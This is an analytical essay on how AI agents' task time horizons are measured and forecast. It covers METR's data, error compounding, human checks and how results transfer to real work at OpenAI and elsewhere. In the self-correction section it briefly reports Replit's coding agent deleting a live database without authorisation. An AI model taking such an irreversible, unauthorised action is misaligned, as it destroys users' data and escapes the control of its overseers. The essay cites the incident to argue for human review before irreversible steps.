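Here λ sets the timescale and κ the shape. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant and the curve matches Ord's. If κ is below 1, the failure rate falls with time. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. He suggested that agents overcome problems as they work, and that people are better at this.

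Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026 because of these results, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6 would give GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 21 minutes, which is much closer to METR's original figure of 25 minutes than the half-life model's 44 is. But the Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, and they differ greatly at high reliability. GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about 2 minutes under the half-life model, half a minute on the logistic curve and 7 seconds on the Weibull curve. Ord considers the 99% horizon "deeply uncertain", which is a serious problem for anyone who needs a reliable agent.

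A failure rate that falls across the whole task suite doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao goes further and proves that, under a standard model of differences between tasks, no logistic or Weibull horizon curve can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

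Zhao uses repeated runs to distinguish between the two explanations. If the failure rate within each task is constant, running a task twice carries the same risk as running a similar task of twice the length once. In the invented example, the agent succeeds in both runs on 45% of two-hour tasks, and it also succeeds on 45% of four-hour tasks. If the failure rate rose during a task, doubling the length would add more risk than repeating the task, so the agent would succeed in both runs of a two-hour task more often than in one run of a four-hour task.

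None of Zhao's main analyses of METR's data gave clear evidence of a falling rate for any AI model. For all five of the strongest models in the original data, pairs of runs launched at different times gave evidence against a constant or falling rate. In the newer data, METR had enough such runs for five strong models, and the same was true of three of them. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and only the tasks that METR had timed people on, the result disappeared for all ten strong models in the newer data.

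The analysis also assumes that long tasks differ from short ones only in length. If longer tasks tend to contain harder problems, the failure rate will seem to rise even though the agent works equally well throughout. Zhao concludes that settling the question requires testing the same task at several lengths.

### Do errors lead to more errors?

Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a much simpler task. They gave AI models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with an assigned number. In each turn, a model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The models needed no outside knowledge and didn't have to plan, so the experiment tested only whether they could keep carrying out simple instructions.

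Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best in the main comparison, made a mistake by the fifteenth turn in more than half of its runs. The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. Wrong totals carried over from earlier turns don't explain this decline, because the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

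To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the problem. The largest models showed almost no such drop. But models of every size made more mistakes when their history contained more errors. The researchers suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to add another error to a text full of them.

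When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the experiment removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approached each turn afresh. Deleting earlier turns also helped models that didn't reason, which suggests that an agent's scaffold can limit the spread of errors by controlling what the model sees.

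The researchers also measured how many additions reasoning models could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,800 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. GPT-5 could therefore do 18 times as many additions as Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though both would be more than 99.8% reliable on a single step.

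GPT-5 rarely made mistakes on these additions, so simple slips probably don't explain most of its failures on two-hour software tasks. Those tasks require the agent to diagnose faults and choose approaches, and a single problem it can't solve may stop it. Such obstacles would also explain why it failed some tasks on every run.

### When self-correction helps

Agents in real work can often undo a mistake, which the formula pⁿ doesn't allow for. When Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs, they found that newer models were much better than GPT-4 at adapting to mistakes, while GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. The newer models still struggled when they got no clear feedback.

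Asking a model to check its own answers is less dependable. In the addition task, self-checking only partly stopped earlier errors from causing more. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that asking a model to reconsider can also make it change a correct answer to a wrong one, and that the result depends on the source of the feedback and the model's training.

Whether a check helps overall depends on how often the agent was already right. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 steps right, and a check fixes half of its ten mistakes. The check helps only if it spoils fewer than five of the 90 correct steps, or about 5.6% of them. If the agent gets 99 steps right, the limit for the same check falls to about 0.5%. An agent that is usually right therefore needs a good reason to change its work, such as a failed test.

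Some experiments use the known answers to stop the model once it is right, which prevents it from changing a correct answer to a wrong one. An agent doing real work doesn't have those answers, so these experiments can make self-correction look more useful than it is.

People can also check the work at intervals. Li, Liu and colleagues calculate how many units of work an agent can do between checks before the chance that all of them are correct falls below a chosen level. A unit might be one cycle of editing, testing and retrying, including any mistakes the agent fixes itself. If each unit has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct stays above 50% for up to 13 units.

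On a 100-unit job, such an agent would have only a 0.6% chance of getting every unit right unaided. If a person checked every 13 units and repaired 99% of the faulty stretches, the risk that any check left an error behind would be at most 3.8%. A single check at the end would reduce that risk to 1%, but only if the person could repair 100 units of accumulated errors as reliably as 13 and all the damage were repairable. Li, Liu and colleagues recommend checking before any irreversible action, and cite a case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database without authorisation.

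## How time horizons have grown and where they stand

Newer AI models can complete much longer tasks than older ones. METR tracks this by plotting each model's time horizon against its release date, and many forecasts of AI progress start from the resulting chart. Witkin notes that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, considers METR's benchmark the best available for predicting when AI will become very capable.

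### How METR draws the trend

The chart's vertical axis is logarithmic, so every doubling takes up the same height, whether from 2 minutes to 4 or from 6 hours to 12. If horizons grow exponentially, the points fall along a straight line, and the doubling time is how long that line takes to rise by one doubling.

These are some of the 50% horizons on METR's current chart. The first five come from METR's January 2026 release and the last from Cotra.

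| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
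| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Any two models give a rough doubling time:

doubling time = time between releases ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about 91 times GPT-4's, which is 6.5 doublings. The two models came out 986 days apart, so the doubling time is 986/6.5, or about 151 days.

Two models released close together give a much less reliable estimate of the doubling time. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from about 5 hours to 12 in two and a half months, which implies a doubling time of two months. But there would have been no growth if Opus 4.6's true horizon were at the bottom of its interval, and the doubling time would be about 20 days if it were at the top.

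METR therefore fits a line to all the models that were at the frontier when they came out, 17 in the first version and 11 in version 1.1. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR calculates the horizons without using release dates, so the method doesn't force the points to rise exponentially.

The chart doesn't include every strong model. METR has limited capacity and sometimes skips a release or publishes a result long after the model comes out. In May 2026 it still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. If one of these had the longest horizon of its time, the chart would show that advance only when METR measured a later model.

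### From seven months to less than four

METR's published doubling times have become shorter:

| Estimate | Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| First suite, all of 2025 included | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| First suite | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| First suite | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
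| Version 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Update of November 2026 | Up to 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

News reports often mix these up. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the original chart shows a doubling every four months. The original paper's figure was seven months, while four is close to the version 1.1 figure for models since 2023.

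Part of the change comes from the choice of starting date. On the first suite, starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time from 196 days to 109, which suggests that growth sped up.

Time horizon estimates also depend on the tasks used. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. Neither model had changed, but the doubling time calculated from the two models' estimates fell from 172 days to 151. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rules for selecting them.

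The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the first suite's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but the two suites' results should have been closer. The interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas these suites share most of their tasks.

Both versions give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019. But METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 for version 1.1 and reused their earlier horizon estimates, so the match does not independently confirm the long-run trend.

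All these January figures also predate METR's correction to its curves, but the correction makes little difference to the trend. It changed recent models' horizons by at most 20%, and cutting Opus 4.5's horizon by that much would lengthen the two-point doubling time from 151 days to 159. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times also have little effect, changing doubling times by less than 10%.

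### Did growth speed up in 2024?

The acceleration was hard to see at first. In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt had thought a large increase in training might produce an eight-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. He concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

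Nguyen and Fithian found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. About three of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 fall in this range, so some of the rapid growth since 2024 may reflect this quirk of the tasks.

But it can't explain the growth in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of an hour, well above the flat stretch. Nine months later, Opus 4.5's horizon was more than five times as long, a doubling every 3.7 months. This estimate compares only two models, but it is close to METR's latest figure.

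### How a test suite runs out

METR can locate an agent's 50% horizon only if the agent fails a fair share of tasks around that length. Claude Opus 4.6 had few such failures. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that take humans over eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably.

As agents fail fewer tasks, the estimate depends on fewer results. Suppose a suite had only five tasks of 16 hours or more, and an agent could complete three of them. Its success rate on those tasks would be 60%, but a faulty scoring program for one task could lower the measured rate to 40%, putting the agent below the 50% threshold at that length.

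METR had reached this point within weeks of enlarging the suite. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes version 1.1 as nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. This preview was the last model METR added before changing the tasks.

A saturated suite can hide either a slowdown or a large jump in capability. If one model could do 20-hour tasks and the next could do 80-hour tasks, both might pass nearly every task in the suite, and the difference between their estimated horizons would depend mostly on the shape of the fitted curve.

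Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. At METR's rates of $50 to $100 an hour, three successful attempts at a 40-hour task would cost $6,000 to $12,000, not counting bonuses and failed attempts. In March 2026, Cotra doubted that her colleagues at METR could create enough suitable tasks to measure the best agents through the end of the year.

### The update of November 2026

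METR released its next set of results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues state in the title of their post that models' capabilities in AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The new suite, TH2, adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in version 1.1, along with some more open-ended ones.

The leading models now have time horizons of about a working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among them and gives the doubling time as 3.6 months. The exponential trend has therefore continued beyond the range the previous suite could measure.

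The figure of a week is rougher than the earlier figures in hours and minutes, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If all the human times were wrong by the same factor, the doubling time would not change.

An error in the time estimates for only the longest tasks would matter more. Going from 5 hours to 40 takes three doublings, or 10.8 months at the reported rate. If the 40-hour tasks actually took 20 hours and the 5-hour estimates were correct, the same progress would be two doublings of 5.4 months each. That is still shorter than the seven-month doubling time in the original paper.

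For the same reason, calculating a doubling time from Opus 4.6's 12 hours on the old suite and GPT-6 Astra's week on the new one would be a mistake. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% the last time METR changed its tasks, and a shift of that size would be more than a third of the gap between the two models on the logarithmic axis.

### A forecast and what followed

Cotra's predictions for 2026 show how much a forecast depends on the choice of trend. When she made them on 14 January, the longest measured horizon was Claude Opus 4.5's, at about five hours. Extending it to the end of the year at each of METR's doubling times gives very different answers:

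| Doubling time | Based on models released | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 20 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 41 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 109 hours |

Cotra started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours. She raised her central estimate to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. She gave a 20% chance that the figure would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40.

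Three weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was half of Cotra's central forecast. On 5 March, she wrote that her forecast had been much too conservative. She found it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

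The time horizon of one working week that METR reported in November is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. It is also close to the value projected from the 131-day doubling time. But the figure is only approximate and comes from a different task suite, so it doesn't settle which trend was right. Cotra's March guess was for software tasks like those in METR's older suite, and agents may have longer horizons on those than on the more open-ended tasks METR has added.

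Small differences in the doubling time matter more in longer forecasts. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 5.6 doublings from a 40-hour week. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would go from a time horizon of a working week to one of a working year in about 20 months, reaching it in the summer of 2028. At 196 days per doubling, they would take three years.

### The case for continued or faster growth

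The simplest argument for extending the exponential trend is that it has fitted the data well. METR compared three curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025: a linear curve, which adds the same number of minutes each year; an exponential curve, which doubles in a constant time; and a hyperbolic curve, which speeds up until it reaches infinity on a definite date. The exponential curve fitted much better than the other two.

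METR also rejects a logistic trend, which looks exponential at first and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It adds that fitting such a curve to the early part alone would make the estimated ceiling very sensitive to small changes in the data. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but one may still exist.

Growth could also get faster if AI speeds up AI research. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each one after that took 10% less time than the one before, the second would take 3.2 months and the third 2.9. Any number of doublings would then take less than 36 months in total. At a steady 3.6 months per doubling, there would be only ten in that time.

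METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main evidence that such a feedback loop has begun. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR found Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast over the past year as before, and that automation by AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted.

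Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside larger amounts of computing. If computing grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
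3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speed-up now needed may be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to her result. If better models speed up research further, progress could accelerate very quickly. Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Each step depends on a rough assumption, and Cotra describes the tenfold figure as very uncertain. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation.

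The assessment measured progress with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rather than with time horizons. METR's public chart shows no comparable jump so far. If anything, the doubling time in the November update, 3.6 months, is longer than the 2.9 months (89 days) reported in January for models since 2024. The two figures use different tasks and probably different periods, so they can't show that growth slowed, but they don't support the idea that it doubled in speed.

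### Training on tasks that a program can check

Much of the recent growth in time horizons may be specific to tasks with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. This works best when a program can do the scoring, as it can in mathematics and much of programming. Training a model to choose promising research directions is much harder, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good.

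METR's older suite consists of tasks that a program can score, so it measures the kind of work that this training improves most. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found a similar pattern across other measures. Progress had accelerated on three of them, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data and could easily have missed one.

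Agents also have longer horizons on tasks that are specified more precisely. By March 2026, they had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into computer instructions), each of which would take a person weeks or months. Cotra concluded that agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, compared with a best measured horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite.

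Even so, the trend reflects real progress, because software that passes its tests is often useful. But a forecast for programming may be a poor guide to management or scientific judgment. Models do worse on the tasks in the new suite that require judgment. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from METR's chart far exceed the task lengths that agents handle inside OpenAI and Google.

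The role of training also affects how long the fast growth can last. If the growth came from AI companies using a rapidly rising share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, it should slow once that share can't rise much further. If it came mainly from better methods, or from AI's help with research, it needn't slow for that reason.

### Horizons from other benchmarks

Researchers can calculate a time horizon from any benchmark with human completion times for its tasks. METR has calculated them in several other fields and found similar exponential trends, but very different horizon lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

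Two estimates of time horizons can grow at the same rate and still reach a milestone at different dates if one is higher than the other. In early 2026, horizons based on WeirdML were doubling about every five months and were almost four times as long as METR's. A factor of four is two doublings, so the WeirdML horizons would have reached the same milestone about ten months earlier. In a field where horizons are a thousand times shorter than in software, agents would be about ten doublings behind, which is a delay of three years at 3.6 months per doubling, or more than five years at 196 days.

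A forecast that agents will do month-long tasks by a certain date therefore needs to specify the kind of task. METR's chart is a reasonable guide for the reporting-software repair, because debugging is typical of METR's task suite, but it would be a poor basis for predicting when an agent could negotiate the contract for that software.

### Are there any year-long tasks?

Even within software, it isn't clear what a horizon of a thousand hours would mean. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the result of the one before. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide. Cotra points out that month-long projects often benefit from a written plan and from being divided into separate pieces, and that projects of several person-years nearly always do.

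If long projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents may not need a year-long horizon to complete a year's work. Once they could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage the project and assign pieces of it to others. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on large projects benefit from an intuitive understanding of the whole that written records don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needed that understanding might itself be a two-month task. But agents are cheap to run and can do tedious work without tiring, so they can keep far more detailed records than human teams do. She therefore expects it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

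One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team, rather than one person, would take. A project that would take one person 1,000 hours but a team of 20 only two working weeks would count as 80 hours. The five-hour software repair would still count as about five hours, because extra people would barely speed it up. On this scale, horizons would probably grow more slowly once they passed a few weeks, because teams shorten the longest projects most.

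## Whether the measurements carry over to real work

A time horizon describes tasks that researchers built or chose for a test, so an agent with a five-hour horizon may not be able to do five hours of a company's own work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, described AI models as unable to reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and called the link between its results and real-world impact unclear.

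### What a test task leaves out

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, with results that a program can score. If the reporting-software repair were a METR task, it would come with a description of the fault, a copy of the program and a hidden set of checks. At the company, the same repair might start with an accountant's complaint that the March totals look odd. The agent would have to find out which totals, learn that another team changed the data format last week, and write a fix that colleagues are willing to maintain.

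The tidier version gives people and agents the same information, which makes the comparison between them fair, and it lets a program score a thousand runs in the same way. But Naam argues that mechanical scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks, even within computer science. METR largely agrees, and describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work, most of which involves other people and goals that no program can score.

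### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure this difference within their own tasks. They listed 16 features that make work messy, such as an environment that changes while the agent works, irreversible mistakes, or a need to seek out missing information. They gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for every feature it had. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

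Among tasks that take people equally long, each extra point on the messiness score lowered agents' average success rate by about 8 percentage points. If an agent completes half of the five-hour tasks with a score of 3, it would complete about 18% of those with a score of 7. The same trend would predict a success rate below zero before the score reached 10, so it can't hold for the messiest jobs, and none of the tasks tested were messy enough to show what happens there.

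Agents improved about as quickly on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half. This suggests that messiness delays progress without stopping it, at least over the narrow range in METR's suite.

### When people judge the whole result

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, although the best agents already had horizons of about an hour. This mismatch prompted another METR study. One possible explanation was that the agents' code passed tests but still needed a lot of work.

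METR (2025) gave an agent 18 issues from two of the projects in the trial. Fifteen came from a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from a Python testing tool with 100,000. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and 4 hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. METR scored the agent's work with the original developer's tests, then had people review it against a rubric.

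The agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the tests about 38% of the time, but none of its work was ready for the project to accept. Common problems were thin test coverage, missing documentation, and poor formatting or code quality. METR estimated that a person would need another 20 to 30 minutes to finish even the attempts that passed, about a third of the time a maintainer took to do the whole job.

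An agent that does two-thirds of the work on 38% of jobs may still save little time. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes checking each attempt, needs 25 more to finish those that pass, and redoes the rest from scratch. The average job then takes about 68 minutes instead of 78. If the check takes 20 minutes, the saving disappears. The agent's usefulness therefore depends on how quickly somebody can tell good work from bad, which a horizon doesn't measure.

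Eighteen issues and one model are a small sample, but later work by METR points the same way. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of three projects to review code that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. METR adjusted this figure because the maintainers also rejected some human-written code that their projects had already accepted.

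The agents in that comparison had only one try, whereas a human contributor can respond to a reviewer's comments and submit again. Some of the rejected code would probably have been accepted after one round of comments. Both studies also tested models from 2025 or earlier. Their results are good evidence that automatic scores overstate how much finished work an agent produces, but not of how large the overstatement is for the newest models.

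### Horizons in other kinds of work

Kwa and Cheng (2025), in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, estimated horizons from benchmarks in several fields. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, they found horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. For tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. An agent that could do two hours of programming might manage only one to three minutes of clicking through menus. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

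Most of these benchmarks had no human timings, so Kwa and Cheng estimated many task lengths. A two- or threefold error wouldn't matter much to a 40-fold gap, but it could change the order of fields with similar horizons.

Mertens and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked workers to judge AI's attempts at tasks from their own occupations. The workers made over 17,000 judgments on more than 3,000 text-based tasks drawn from the US government's descriptions of jobs. Models from mid-2024 produced work of minimally acceptable quality on about half of the tasks that take people three to four hours. By the third quarter of 2025 the rate was about 65%.

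This result is far more favourable than METR's, whose horizons for models from mid-2024 were under half an hour. So AI doesn't always look worse when people judge realistic work. The tasks needed only a written answer, and a minimally acceptable report is easier to produce than a program that a single mistake can break.

Mertens and colleagues also found that success fell only gradually as tasks got longer, unlike in METR's data. A horizon is a poor summary of results like these because a small change in the success rate can change the horizon greatly. If the log-odds of success fell by just 0.1 each time the human time doubled, raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 55% would make its 50% horizon four times as long. With the slope of GPT-5's curve, 0.57, the same improvement would lengthen the horizon by only 28%. In fields where task length has little effect on success, the success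 rate on tasks of a given length is more informative.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November 2026 update includes tasks that no program can score. In one, AI models design new evaluations for METR, and its researchers grade the designs. In another, the models score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring the arguments.

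However, the models are improving at the design task. METR rates newer ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for those of a year earlier. This needn't contradict the verdict that none of the designs was useful, since a design can be competent even if METR wouldn't fund it.

These tasks resemble an AI researcher's work more than fixing a known bug does, but it is hard to measure a trend on them. A researcher's idea of a useful evaluation may change as the field does, whereas a program gives the same code the same score every year. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

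### What agents finish for OpenAI's researchers

Records of ordinary work involve no artificial tasks. In autumn 2026, OpenAI published two sets of figures on the jobs its researchers give to agents. Its definitions differ from METR's in three ways.

- Task length is an estimate of how long a person would take, not a measured time.
- An AI classifier judges success, and OpenAI's September figures leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes.
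- Researchers are free to help. In September, OpenAI reported success rates and intervention rates side by side, while its main November figures count only successes without any intervention.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could distort the success rate a great deal. Suppose 46 tasks clearly succeed, 54 clearly fail, and the classifier labels another 50 uncertain. The reported success rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%.

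The November post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, compares March with October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows of the table below. The horizons in the other two rows come from fitting a METR-style curve to those rates, assuming the two groups of tasks take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

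| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon barely moved because success improved most on the longer tasks. This made the curve of success against task length shallower, so it reaches 80% only at very short tasks. The 80% figures are rough extrapolations, since each curve has only two points and neither is below two hours.

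OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, which could account for part of the improvement. If a team split its requests evenly between monitoring training runs, where agents succeeded 79% of the time, and writing inference code, where they succeeded 25% of the time, its overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring made up 70% of its requests, the rate would rise to about 63% with the same agents.

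Researchers' accounts are also mixed. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. This suggests that an agent can fail more than half of its longer tasks and still be very valuable to someone who knows when to step in.

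### Are real horizons 33 times shorter?

Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the horizons one would expect from METR's chart are 33 times the horizon for agents' work inside OpenAI and 41 times that inside Google. He takes Google's data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document on how the company designed and evaluated the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the card as updated on 13 October 2026.

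Another of Naam's comparisons can be used to estimate the hours behind these ratios. He puts the 80% horizon of the most capable models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI, close to the rough 16 in the table, and about 9 minutes for Google. If the ratios of 33 and 41 use the same internal figures, the expected horizons for the two companies' models are about 6.6 and 6.2 hours.

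These longer horizons are estimates, not METR measurements. They are based on each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and assume that scores and horizons are related as they were for earlier models. METR's November results allow a partial check. The leading models had 50% horizons of about a working week, and METR's 80% horizons have usually been a tenth to a quarter as long as its 50% horizons. That would put these models' 80% horizons at about 4 to 10 hours. The 6.6-hour estimate falls within that range, but the 26.7-hour estimate looks much too high, as do the ratios of 133 and 177.

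Even if METR's estimate is sound, the ratio of 33 compares different quantities. METR estimates how long a newcomer to the project would take. OpenAI's September post gives only the estimated time "a human" would take, which would be much shorter if it meant one of OpenAI's own researchers. If the two differed by the factor of 5 to 18 that METR found between contractors and maintainers, a rough correction would lower the ratio from 33 to between 2 and 7.

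The companies also treat human help differently from METR. A METR task contains everything the agent needs, and nobody is there to answer questions. An OpenAI researcher may leave out a detail and supply it ten minutes later, and a job that succeeds after that message doesn't count as unaided. In October, 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks succeeded unaided. If more than half of all successful tasks of that length involved an intervention, as in the September data, the success rate with or without help would be over 70%. OpenAI changed its method between the two posts, so this is only a guide to how much the definition could matter.

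Some requests may also be impossible for anyone to finish without help, because the idea behind them doesn't work or the agent can't access a system it needs. Naam lists this among the objections to his essay. If 15% of requests at every length were like this, October's success rates on the others would be 54% and 41%, and the implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 34. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent could reach an 80% success rate at any length. Such requests affect a 50% horizon much less, so it would be a fairer basis for comparison.

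The ratio may also exaggerate the difference in ability. Both companies' internal horizons fall between about 2 and 30 minutes, the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks. If real tasks follow the same pattern, which nobody has tested, a small gain in ability could raise a 12-minute horizon to 30 minutes.

Naam is right that someone who read METR's chart and expected agents to finish six hours of research unaided 80% of the time would be badly disappointed. But the ratios can't show that METR's measurements are wrong, because METR and the companies measured different tasks under different rules. His further claim that horizons inside OpenAI are growing far more slowly than forecasts imply also depends on the success threshold. It fits the 80% horizons in the table, which are nearly flat, but not the 50% horizons, which more than doubled in seven months.

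Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on employees' real tasks than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about how to interpret that gap. A direct test would be to time METR's contractors on a sample of OpenAI's real requests. If the contractors took ten times as long as OpenAI's estimates, the choice of person would account for most of the factor of 33.

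### Epoch AI tries to automate its own jobs

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six AI models 11 tasks of its own choosing, based on its staff's regular work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It judged the results by the rubrics it would use for an employee, where 100% means that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

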